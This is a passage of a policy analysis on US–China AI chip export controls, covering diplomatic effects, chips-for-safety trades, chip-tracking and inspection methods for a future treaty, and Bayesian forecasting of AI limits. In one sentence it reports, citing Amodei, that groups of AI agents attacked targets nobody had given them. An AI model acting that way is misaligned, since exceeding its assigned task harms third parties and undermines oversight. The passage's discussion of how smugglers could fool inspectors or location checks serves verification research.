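Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks Anthropic's paper leaves out the diplomatic harm its recommendations would do. Domino Theory quotes his warning that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

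Tightening could do this damage by causing resentment or suspicion. Mallaby, who stresses resentment, told The Wire China, a business magazine, that anyone on the receiving end would see the controls as "an act of aggression" because they withhold chips, chipmaking machines and the help of people with American connections.

Suspicion seems the more serious obstacle. Some of the Americans who ask China to slow down for everyone's safety also say that it must not catch up, so Chinese officials cannot easily tell which purpose a given safety proposal serves. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces this mix of motives to 2021 and 2022, when American concern shifted from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular.

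Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the newsletter ChinAI, makes a more measured complaint in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He accepts that tighter controls might be justified despite their drawbacks, but he wants Anthropic to admit that they undermine cooperation. He also doubts that a large lead is safer, citing a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competitors reduces the danger under some conditions. That result concerns the number of teams, not how far ahead one of them is, so it bears on American policy only indirectly.

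One objection is that Beijing has protested before and still attended AI talks. McGuire adds a Cold War precedent. The United States developed permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone without a code from arming a nuclear weapon, and quietly cooperated with Moscow on them despite the two governments' hostility. But neither side had to give up a weapon to do that, so the precedent shows that rivals can share safety techniques, which is a smaller step than accepting limits.

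The damage may show up in what officials discuss, even if they keep meeting. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024 wanted the export controls lifted. This fits Triolo's view that the controls crowded out the safety discussion. McGuire takes the same meeting as proof that Beijing cared about chips and not safety. Chinese diplomats would complain about chips under either account, so their complaints can't show which is right.

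The loosenings of 2025 didn't show how Beijing behaves after real relief from chip controls, because Washington was then the side with no interest in AI talks. Until there is a better test, the signs to watch for after a tightening are postponed sessions, agendas dominated by chips, and joint texts that shrink or disappear. The lack of a joint text at Shenzhen fits this pattern, though there are other explanations for it.

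### Slowing down while holding on to the chips

In the autumn of 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to combine limits on AI with tighter chip controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and groups of AI agents had recently attacked targets nobody had given them (Amodei, 2026). His plan has three steps: companies admit outside evaluators, democratic countries coordinate on standards and pace, and those countries then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows.

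The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while proposing restrictions to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, and People's Daily Online raised the same suspicion in the headline of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Anthropic does stand to gain if its Chinese competitors get fewer chips, which is a reason to check the essay's premises carefully but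 doesn't make them false. The foreign ministry was milder and talked about cooperation and the dangers of confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026).

The commerce ministry condemned the essay, yet less than two weeks after the essay appeared, it announced the first session of the AI dialogue. Beijing can evidently denounce a position in public and still negotiate with a government that partly shares it, though a chief executive's essay is a much smaller provocation than a government rule.

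In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summarised the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praised the plan for a US–China incident hotline and called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In December he said he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He may think that condition is unlikely to be met.

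Supporting both chip controls and a slowdown makes more sense than Xiang allows. If China is eight months behind and American companies give up six months of progress, their lead shrinks to two months unless something slows China as well. Chip controls are supposed to do that until an agreement can. On this plan, tightening controls prepares the way for limits on AI, and Amodei's support for controls does not imply opposition to an agreement. But he and Chinese officials cannot see each other's intentions, and the officials see a request to slow down from a company that also wants them to have fewer chips.

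### Selling the chips for a safety pact

Mallaby supported the controls in a newspaper essay in January 2023. He changed his mind in 2026 after eight days in China and about 30 conversations on AI, in which people kept bringing up safety unprompted. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. He admits this is thin evidence, and his translator told him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but acceleration.

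The pact Mallaby has in mind would keep dangerous models from criminals and terrorists. Both governments would review powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and would stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He thinks other countries would have to go along, because none of them has its own supply of chips and models. He would not give up the export controls unilaterally, but he thinks Washington should consider easing them if Beijing asked for that in exchange for a pact, since the controls have left China only about six months behind.

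This last premise also weakens his argument. If the controls barely slow China down, Washington loses little by lifting them, but Beijing also gains little and should concede little in return. A trade makes sense only if relief is worth more to Beijing than the controls are worth to Washington. That could be true if the controls mainly cost Chinese companies money and hurt the Chinese government's pride, while adding little to American security. Chinese companies want the chips. Anthropic's paper quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". But any pact would be with the Chinese government, which has kept most of its companies' H200s out of the mainland.

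Beijing would apparently concede nothing for H200s on the current terms. The Fudan researchers think the terms are part of the reason, because accepting American testing and a payment to the American government would mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. They doubt that China will take "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, and they note that Chinese-made AI accelerators made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China's market in 2025. A safety promise written into the licence would add another American condition to an offer that Beijing already dislikes. A pact that bound both countries equally would at least avoid that objection.

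Beijing might concede something in exchange for Blackwell chips, chipmaking tools or memory, but hardly a cap on computing power. Chips are an odd thing to offer for a cap, because the cap would reduce their value. They would be better offered in exchange for rules on testing or release. Outsiders can also see whether a company has published a model, so Mallaby's proposed ban on publishing dangerous weights, an important part of the pact, would need no inspectors. McGuire agrees that such models are dangerous, but he warned Mallaby that an American ban would raise free-speech problems.

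Critics of the trade mostly doubt that China would keep its side. Singer notes that Washington turned down "chips for safety" in 2024 and thinks it should do so again. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that making AI safe takes genuine, sustained effort, which no government will make as a concession to another. This argument is convincing for testing, which an insincere regulator could do superficially for years, but less so for a visible act such as withholding weights.

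Delivered chips also keep working after a promise lapses. McGuire pointed out in the debate that an American cloud company can cut off a Chinese customer at once, whereas ending chip exports takes years to have an effect. That suggests rented computing power would be safer to trade than chips. Mallaby objected that a cloud company may not know which accounts are Chinese, but a licence that named the customer would mostly solve that problem. Since November, large rentals of exported chips to Chinese companies have needed licences, which Washington can now offer in a trade.

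If governments followed Mallaby's advice, they would agree to looser chip controls and a commitment on AI in the same deal, and the officials who ran the AI dialogue would help negotiate both. No loosening so far has happened this way. His argument also implies that loosening controls in exchange for something else is a setback, because Washington has then made a concession it might have used to get an AI pact.

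### Loosening and the race

Those who want a longer lead think loosening does harm. Tarun Chhabra led the American team at Geneva and later testified to the Senate for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Harvey 2026, *Anthropic CEO*). The comparison is overstated because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI chips are mostly used for harmless purposes.

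In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, looser controls, smuggling and rented chips have brought Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Companies in both countries rush to release models, and neither government wants to be the first to regulate. McGuire also criticizes how Washington has bargained. He calls the policy of 2025 and 2026 "incoherent" and thinks H200 sales could give China about as much computing power as its own factories produce in a year. Washington got a share of the revenue from those chips but no commitment on AI.

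One reply is that China will catch up anyway. According to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, the controls have slowed China but are "only postponing the inevitable". CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes a wider camp that thinks strict controls encourage rival technology, which may end up better than the original. Triolo told AI Proem, a newsletter on Chinese AI, that the main effect of the controls is that China now works on chips, memory, software and cloud services as one system.

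Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, and that Huawei will produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire gave Mallaby the same 4 percent figure, presenting it as his own estimate, so his figure and Anthropic's probably count as one piece of evidence.

How much a postponement is worth depends on when AI becomes decisive. If that happens by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a delay of two or three years would provide most of the benefit anyone could want. Ding thinks it will take a decade or longer, because electricity and other general-purpose technologies took that long to spread through economies and armies. In that case the United States would use up its advantage early and face an independent Chinese chip industry by the time AI became decisive. Since Ding wrote in May 2026, AI has begun to speed up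 its own development. This supports the shorter timetable for what models can do, but is weaker evidence of how fast armies and companies will put them to use.

Another reply is that American companies are racing each other. They have been ahead of China throughout the controls, and they have still sped up. Amodei wrote in his September essay that commercial incentives make a race to the bottom worse. In a 2025 interview with Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, he denied that fear of a race conflicts with support for export controls, because he was worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. That answer addresses the race between the two countries but not the one among American companies. A lead over China gives those companies the chance to slow down, but they also need a reason to trust each other, which is why the second step of Amodei's plan is coordination among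 companies in democratic countries.

Loosening export controls can narrow the US lead in AI only if the chips reach China. The January 2026 loosening can't have narrowed it much, since Beijing let in so few H200s. The argument that loosening narrows the lead and so discourages regulation can be tested only after large deliveries. If it is right, Chinese models would then catch up, and American politicians would cite China more often as a reason not to regulate.

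### Keeping chips and safety apart

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander of the Brookings Institution want to keep the AI dialogue separate from chips. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), they describe it as a regular exchange between technical experts, without trading concessions. They say Washington should not offer chips in exchange for safety concessions or use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. They would even avoid pressing China to restrict open-source models, because Beijing would see that as another form of containment.

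Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls his version "AI safety in parallel". Each country tests its models and builds safeguards for its own benefit, and the two share what they learn. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He expects American officials to learn from technical discussion whether their Chinese counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, though he doesn't expect them to believe Chinese promises.

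MacCarthy and Schonander use the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as their model. The US and China each had their own reasons for keeping humans in control of the decision to use these weapons, and neither made this conditional on the other doing the same. They negotiated only when and how to say so.

On this view, the direction of chip controls should predict little about AI diplomacy, and the dates roughly fit this. But they are weak support, because tightening could help diplomacy in one way and hurt it in another, and if these effects offset each other, the dates would look the same as if tightening had no effect.

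But Beijing may not accept the separation. Fudan academics call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. They have a point, because a Chinese official can't check whether an American safety proposal is sincere but can count the chips that arrive, and allowing them requires Washington to give something up. But judging sincerity also requires knowing why the chips did or didn't arrive. Washington licensed the H200 and Beijing kept most of the chips out, which to an American looks like a test that China failed. The Fudan academics blame American conditions. So deliveries are easy to verify, but what they show about sincerity is still disputed. These academics don't set policy, though Chinese diplomats at Geneva also treated chips as part of the subject.

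MacCarthy and Schonander can reply that the two countries can work on safety in parallel without either proving it is sincere. If China tests models for help with biological weapons because it fears such weapons, American chip policy gives it no reason to stop. This argument works well for talks and shared statements, and probably for an incident channel, but not for limits that have to be checked. A country that accepts a cap on training gives up something it wants, and will do so only if its rival does too. Sheehan accepts this, and thinks binding agreements are probably not possible for now. If they become possible, it will be hard to keep chip policy separate from safety talks, because the negotiators will have to decide how much computing power each side may have.

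McGuire also wants chips kept off the agenda of the AI dialogue, but he relies on the export controls to change what China says in the talks. Sheehan, by contrast, wants each government to act on safety regardless of what the other does.

### Where the readings agree and where they clash

The table shows what five kinds of change imply under each view. "Better" means checkable limits become more likely. Several entries are inferences, because nobody has applied these arguments to every case.

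| Change | Widen the lead | Avoid provocation | Trade for a pact | Keep separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad tightening, such as the remote-access rule | Better, after a year or more | Worse, at once | Mixed: more to trade, more resentment | Little change |
| Chips allowed in return for money or minerals | Worse, if they arrive | Slightly better | Worse: a concession spent | Little change |
| Chips that Washington allows and Beijing refuses | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
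| Quiet action against smugglers | Slightly better | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Chips or tools in return for a commitment on AI | Worse | Better | Better | Worse |

The views agree, or nearly agree, on the middle of the table. None gives a reason to expect limits on AI because Beijing has turned down another licence or prosecutors have caught another smuggler. They also give little support to the popular belief that loosening controls in exchange for money or minerals is good news. Only those who worry about provocation would expect it to help, and Fudan's complaint about conditions suggests it would earn less goodwill than they hope.

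They disagree most sharply about a direct exchange of chips for a commitment on AI. Mallaby would welcome it, McGuire would expect China to cheat, and Sheehan would expect China to carry out the commitment badly. Such an exchange would still be clear evidence that the two governments were close to an agreement or had just made one, whatever the agreement later achieved.

Broad tightening is the most common change, and its effect is harder to interpret. The opposing views may both be right, because they concern different periods. Tightening causes resentment and suspicion within weeks, while an American lead takes years to grow. The same rule could make a joint text less likely at the next summit and a real limit more likely in 2029. The evidence for either effect is weak so far, because Beijing has kept attending talks after tightenings and the American lead is still a matter of months.

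## Controls that could also help enforce an agreement

If the US and China agreed to limit AI, each would have to check that the other was complying. Enforcing some export controls develops part of this ability, because it requires finding out where chips are and who uses them. Other controls keep chips from a buyer without providing this information. Avellar and Grunewald, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), see export enforcement as a chance to test tools for a later agreement.

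### Why a limit on training means counting chips

Nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training, but inspectors can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training takes by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Many proposals therefore cap the number of operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). By the paper's calculation, a run that size would take two years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and less than 12 days on a thousand.

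*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the bookkeeping this allows, called compute accounting. A data centre's operator declares what its chips did, proves as much of the declaration as it can, and shows that the unproven chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the speed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A centre with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year, so the operator would have to prove how it used about 97 percent of them. The method fails if the centre has another thousand hidden chips.

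### A chip registry

A registry lists each chip's serial number, its owner and where it should be. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one. BIS has no such list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show total past shipments but not what is at a site today.

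A registry can expose contradictions, such as two companies claiming the same chip, but it can't show that a chip is where the owner says. Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing entries at random. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This would not disrupt a data centre much, since one study found that operators already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. Export enforcers have not yet tried this, and under a treaty China would presumably want to send its chips somewhere other than an American embassy.

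### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check uses the fact that signals take time to travel. It works in four steps:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge.
2. The chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and halves it to get the one-way time.
4. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the one-way time in milliseconds multiplied by 200 gives the maximum distance in kilometres.

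Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets an answer from the chip after 10 milliseconds. The one-way time is 5 milliseconds, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. If the answer took 30 milliseconds, the limit would be 3,000 kilometres and the chip could be in Shenzhen. It could also be in Johor on a slow network, so a slow answer would give investigators a reason to look but wouldn't prove that the chip had been moved.

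Someone trying to cheat might use a radio link to send signals faster than fibre can carry them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore also considers using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. No signal can travel faster than that, but honest owners might be unable to prove their chips' location more than half the time.

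*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that owners can delay a chip's replies but can't make a signal travel faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen look close to Singapore, a smuggler would have to take over the landmark that times the replies, or extract the chip's key and let a device in Singapore answer for it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by physical quirks instead of keys, a method that recognised up to 100 percent of them in small tests.

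The technology is close to ready. Researchers have run a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's trade association called tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

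The method has two large gaps. A chip can't respond to a signal while it is packed in a crate, so smugglers can still divert it in transit, and the delay doesn't show what the chip is computing. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that signal checks backed by physical inspections are the best way to locate chips, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to their shortcomings.

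### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can arrive with a list of serial numbers, count the chips and check a random sample. This could begin at once if governments let them in, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective but intrusive. But inspectors can be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with allegedly using dummy servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the equipment works.

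Inspectors also miss sites they don't know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on individual facilities in Iraq in the 1980s and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to learn what the chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method, still at the research stage, in which the inspecting side records a short code, or fingerprint, for all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Counters inside chips, for example, could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread. Scher and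 Thiergart think inspectors with enough access could often substitute for such mechanisms in the meantime.

### Two treaties that would use export controls

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. A new international AI agency would set safety and security standards, and members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met them. The plan has four phases: a registry, audits of who holds each chip, security features inside chips, and finally withholding chips from countries that stay out.

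To qualify, China would have to regulate its largest training runs, track its advanced chips and accept monitoring by the agency. It could then import chips again. Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, so China would be applying to join under rules its rivals had written. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, but argues that the plan at least gives China a way out of the controls.

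The plan relies on China wanting the chips. Belfield reasons that a country has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier because they age so quickly. But since Beijing has turned away most of the H200s on offer, the reward would have to be a better chip than the H200.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published their draft treaty in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until it is safe. The draft would ask the same of China as of the United States:

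- Within 120 days, move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities, register it, and update the register at least every 90 days.
- Give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval.
- Admit inspectors to data centres and let them monitor chip factories.
- End training above 10²⁴ operations, submit smaller runs down to 10²² for approval, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

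These are severe terms. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used three times the limit to train its V3 model, and the United States would give up its lead. In return, the two countries would be the only founding members of the governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Export controls would continue, but they would target countries outside the treaty, and China would help enforce them. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is willing to sign this yet, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency.

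### Backdoors, and who runs the check

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip the US government had just agreed to let the company sell in China. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. US bills on chip tracking appear to have contributed to the concern, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches.

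Nvidia had a good case on the narrow technical point, because measuring a delay requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, points out that the bill also rules out reading it as a demand for a kill switch. But Beijing had reason to be wary. In August, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments, a story relayed in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Foster now plans a bill that would prevent an advanced chip from connecting until someone had verified its licence, which a Chinese buyer could fairly call a kill switch.

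The same location checks can help enforce US export controls or a treaty, depending on who owns the landmark servers, who sees the results, and whether American chips are checked too. CSET recommends that a trusted third party certified by BIS run the servers, which would avoid conflicts of interest in enforcement but would hardly look neutral to Beijing. A treaty could instead let each country run its own landmarks, much as each side verified the first SALT agreements with its own satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which a chip calculates its own position and proves only that it is inside an allowed area.

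### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Smuggling would make it harder to count the chips in China later. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and anyone holding such chips has a reason not to declare them. A treaty could offer an amnesty, but inspectors would still have to look for chips that remained undeclared.

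In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that finding hidden chips is the weakest part of any verification scheme. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its large cooling plant, but at 1,000 the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. One percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate would be 6,600 chips, too few for satellites to detect reliably. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under two days. Better methods also cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds a year, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

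Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to join a treaty. That is true globally, but within China the controls have led to some chips being hidden and given Beijing another reason to make its own.

Chinese-made chips would not appear in Nvidia's sales records or carry its keys. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales did not seem to be changing China's push for its own AI hardware, so the share of China's AI chips that Washington can track alone will probably shrink. This would affect a joint count less. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip factories to remain easier to find than hidden data centres, and inspectors could count chips as they left the production line. But the inspectors would need Beijing's permission, which US export rules cannot provide.

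### A test for the next control

A new control could help both sides verify a later agreement if it creates a record of where chips are or what they do, and if Chinese officials could check that record and American companies could keep the same kind of record. Otherwise, it only limits what one side can get from the other.

| Control | What it records | Use in a later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Little beyond licence applications | Almost none |
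| Affiliates Rule | Who owns Chinese buyers | Almost none |
| H200 conditions, January 2026 | Shipments, buyers and some remote users | Some, if Washington shared the records |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Large rentals to Chinese companies | Some, as practice in tracking who uses chips |
| Chip Security Act, if passed | Location or stock of exported chips | Most, if both countries could run the checks |
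| Hidden trackers | Routes of suspicious shipments | None, and they feed suspicion |

A control could help enforce an agreement even if no one in Washington wants one, since officials mostly write such rules to catch smugglers. Even the Chip Security Act would track only exported chips. A treaty would also need to cover the chips that stay in the United States, which are the ones Beijing would most want to count.

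## Turning a control change into an updated forecast

Once forecasters know what a control change does, who made it and how Beijing responded, they still have to decide how many percentage points to move their forecast. Most changes justify moving it by less than one point, though a few, none of which has happened yet, would justify moving it by dozens.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5 percent chance is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.0526 (1 to 19). The forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which raises the forecast if the ratio is above 1 and lowers it if the ratio is below 1. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability.

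All the probabilities in the worked examples, the update table and the watch list are illustrative judgements rather than measurements. Readers can replace them with their own.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance to checkable limits by the end of 2030. BIS then closes another route by which Chinese companies get chips, without mentioning AI talks. The forecaster puts the probability of such a tightening in any given half-year at 0.6 if limits were coming and 0.7 if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 0.86. The odds therefore fall from 0.0526 to 0.0451, a probability of 4.3 percent. The forecast drops by only 0.7 percentage points, even if the rule dominated the news for a week.

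Even the direction of the update is uncertain. Washington has made a medium or large tightening in five of the nine half-years since October 2022, counting the current one, a rate of 0.56. That rate helps estimate the second number, how often Washington tightens when no limits are close, but there is no record from which to estimate the first. If the second number is 0.56 instead of 0.7, the same tightening would *raise* the forecast, to 5.3 percent. A forecaster who can't justify the gap between the two numbers should leave the forecast unchanged.

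Washington could also loosen controls in a way it never has, by licensing chips for China under a published text that makes the licences depend on a Chinese commitment about AI. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.2 if limits are coming, since most ways of reaching limits would not involve such a bargain, and 0.02 if they are not. The ratio of 10 raises the odds to 0.526 and the forecast from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

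Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible futures, 50 end in limits, and the written bargain appears in 10 of those. The other 950 end without limits, and the bargain appears in 19 of them. So limits follow in 10 of the 29 futures that contain the bargain. In the other 19, the commitment might cover only testing, or one side might drop it.

### One event can move talks and leave limits alone

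Each level of the outcome ladder needs its own likelihood ratio. Suppose Washington offers some relief from export controls to keep the trade truce going. The table sorts 100 illustrative futures by what happens to AI diplomacy and shows how many in each group include that relief.

| Future | Number | Number with trade relief |
|---|---|---|
| Talks that lead to checkable limits | 5 | 2 |
| Talks without limits | 55 | 28 |
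| No talks | 40 | 10 |

Before the news, the chance of talks was 60 percent and the chance of limits was 5 percent. Afterwards, only the 40 futures with relief remain. Talks happen in 30 of them, so the chance of talks has risen to 75 percent. Limits happen in 2 of the 40, so the chance of limits is still 5 percent.

Relief makes talks more likely but doesn't make limits more likely, even though limits require talks, because in these numbers most relief comes from governments that want a calm trading relationship and little else. Governments heading for limits would have some reason to hold back the concession for an AI bargain.

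A dialogue can also achieve its own aims without leading to a more ambitious agreement. The technical exchanges that MacCarthy and Schonander propose could be useful for ten years without officials ever discussing a cap on training.

### An update table

The table gives an illustrative likelihood ratio for six kinds of change at each level. It assumes that the change comes as a surprise.

| Kind of change | Talks | Shared statements | Working mechanisms | Checkable limits |
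|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosening for revenue | No change (1) | No change (1) | No change (1) | Slightly down (0.9) |
| Loosening for trade relief | Up (2) | Slightly up (1.3) | Slightly up (1.2) | No change (1) |
| Tightening after a scandal | Slightly down (0.9) | Slightly down (0.8) | Slightly down (0.9) | No change (1) |
| Tightening by statute | No change (1) | No change (1) | No change (1) | Slightly down (0.9) |
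| Loosening conditional on an AI commitment | Already happened | Already happened, if both publish it | Strongly up (8) | Strongly up (10) |
| Joint announcement with no AI condition | Up (2) | Up (2) | Slightly up (1.4) | Slightly up (1.1) |

Allowing chip sales in exchange for revenue barely changes the forecast, because Washington wants revenue whether or not an agreement is coming. It slightly lowers the odds of an agreement to limit AI, because the US gives up a concession it could have traded for those limits.

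Trade relief gets a likelihood ratio of 2 for talks only because the AI dialogue has met under the trade consultation mechanism since September 2026, so relief that preserves the trade truce also keeps that forum open. In 2025, when four loosenings of the controls led to no AI talks, the right ratio was closer to 1.

A scandal makes a tightening likely whatever the state of US–China relations. BIS released the remote-access rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) relays Axios's reporting that Trump had approved action three times over the previous year. The Treasury had pushed for it, but Commerce had delayed because Lutnick worried about trade tensions with China. The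 scandal therefore probably explains the rule's timing, but the policy was much older than the Shenzhen summit. If a tightening after such a scandal has a probability of 0.9 whether or not limits are on the way, the likelihood ratio is 1.

A statute shows the mood of Congress, which matters mainly for limits. A joint announcement shows that the two bureaucracies can agree on wording, which is necessary for a shared statement but only a first step toward a limit. Some changes fit two rows. The November 2025 suspensions, for example, were both trade relief and part of a joint deal. In such cases a forecaster should use the larger ratio rather than multiply the two, because both rows describe the same bargain.

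### Counting one decision three times

Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, BIS published the rule in January 2026, and Washington granted licences in May. Suppose a forecaster, more generous than the table, gives a loosening a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of an agreement. Applying that ratio once raises a 5 percent forecast to 7.3 percent. Applying it to all three headlines multiplies the odds by 3.4 and raises the forecast to 15 percent, but this counts a single decision three times.

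For each later step, the forecaster should estimate how likely it was given the steps before it. After the announcement, a rule was very likely with or without an agreement. If the probabilities were 0.9 with an agreement and 0.85 without, the ratio is 1.06 and the forecast rises from 7.3 to 7.7 percent. If licences were then equally likely in both cases, they don't change the forecast.

Lists of evidence make it easy to count the same event more than once. The Metaculus page for *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, a question that drew about 1,800 people and resolved No in March 2026, lists news items and labels each with the direction in which it should move the forecast. Beijing's refusal of the H200 appears as a general entry, as a Guardian report from 17 January and as a report of Huang's comments on 2 February, so a reader who adjusts the forecast for every entry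 counts the refusal three times.

The remote-access rule is already in force, with a 90-day grace period only for existing operators. Inquisitr mistakenly reported in November 2026 that the rule would take effect in 90 days. A headline in February 2027 announcing that the rule "takes effect" would describe the same tightening, not a new one.

### Reacting to expected news

Chow reported in July 2026 that supporters were moving three chip measures into the defence bill. Several events since then have each looked like fresh bad news. When Tim Scott backed the measures on 3 December, Politico called it a "significant endorsement", according to Political Wire. The final text, two votes and a signature could follow.

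Little of this should surprise anyone by December. According to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. On 30 November it also announced that customers abroad who rent out its chips must adopt software that can track processors for US government audits, so it has already started preparing for the kind of tracking that the bill would require.

Suppose the chance that Congress passes the chip measures is 0.85 if limits are coming and 0.90 if they are not. Passage would lower a 5 percent forecast of limits to 4.7 percent. Failure would be 1.5 times as likely if limits are coming (0.15 versus 0.10), so it would raise the forecast to 7.3 percent. Because failure is the less expected result, it would move the forecast nearly nine times as far as passage would.

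The two new forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the original forecast of 5 percent. A forecaster who is already sure that next month's forecast will be 4.7 percent should lower it to 4.7 percent today.

### Treating a summit-season gesture as policy

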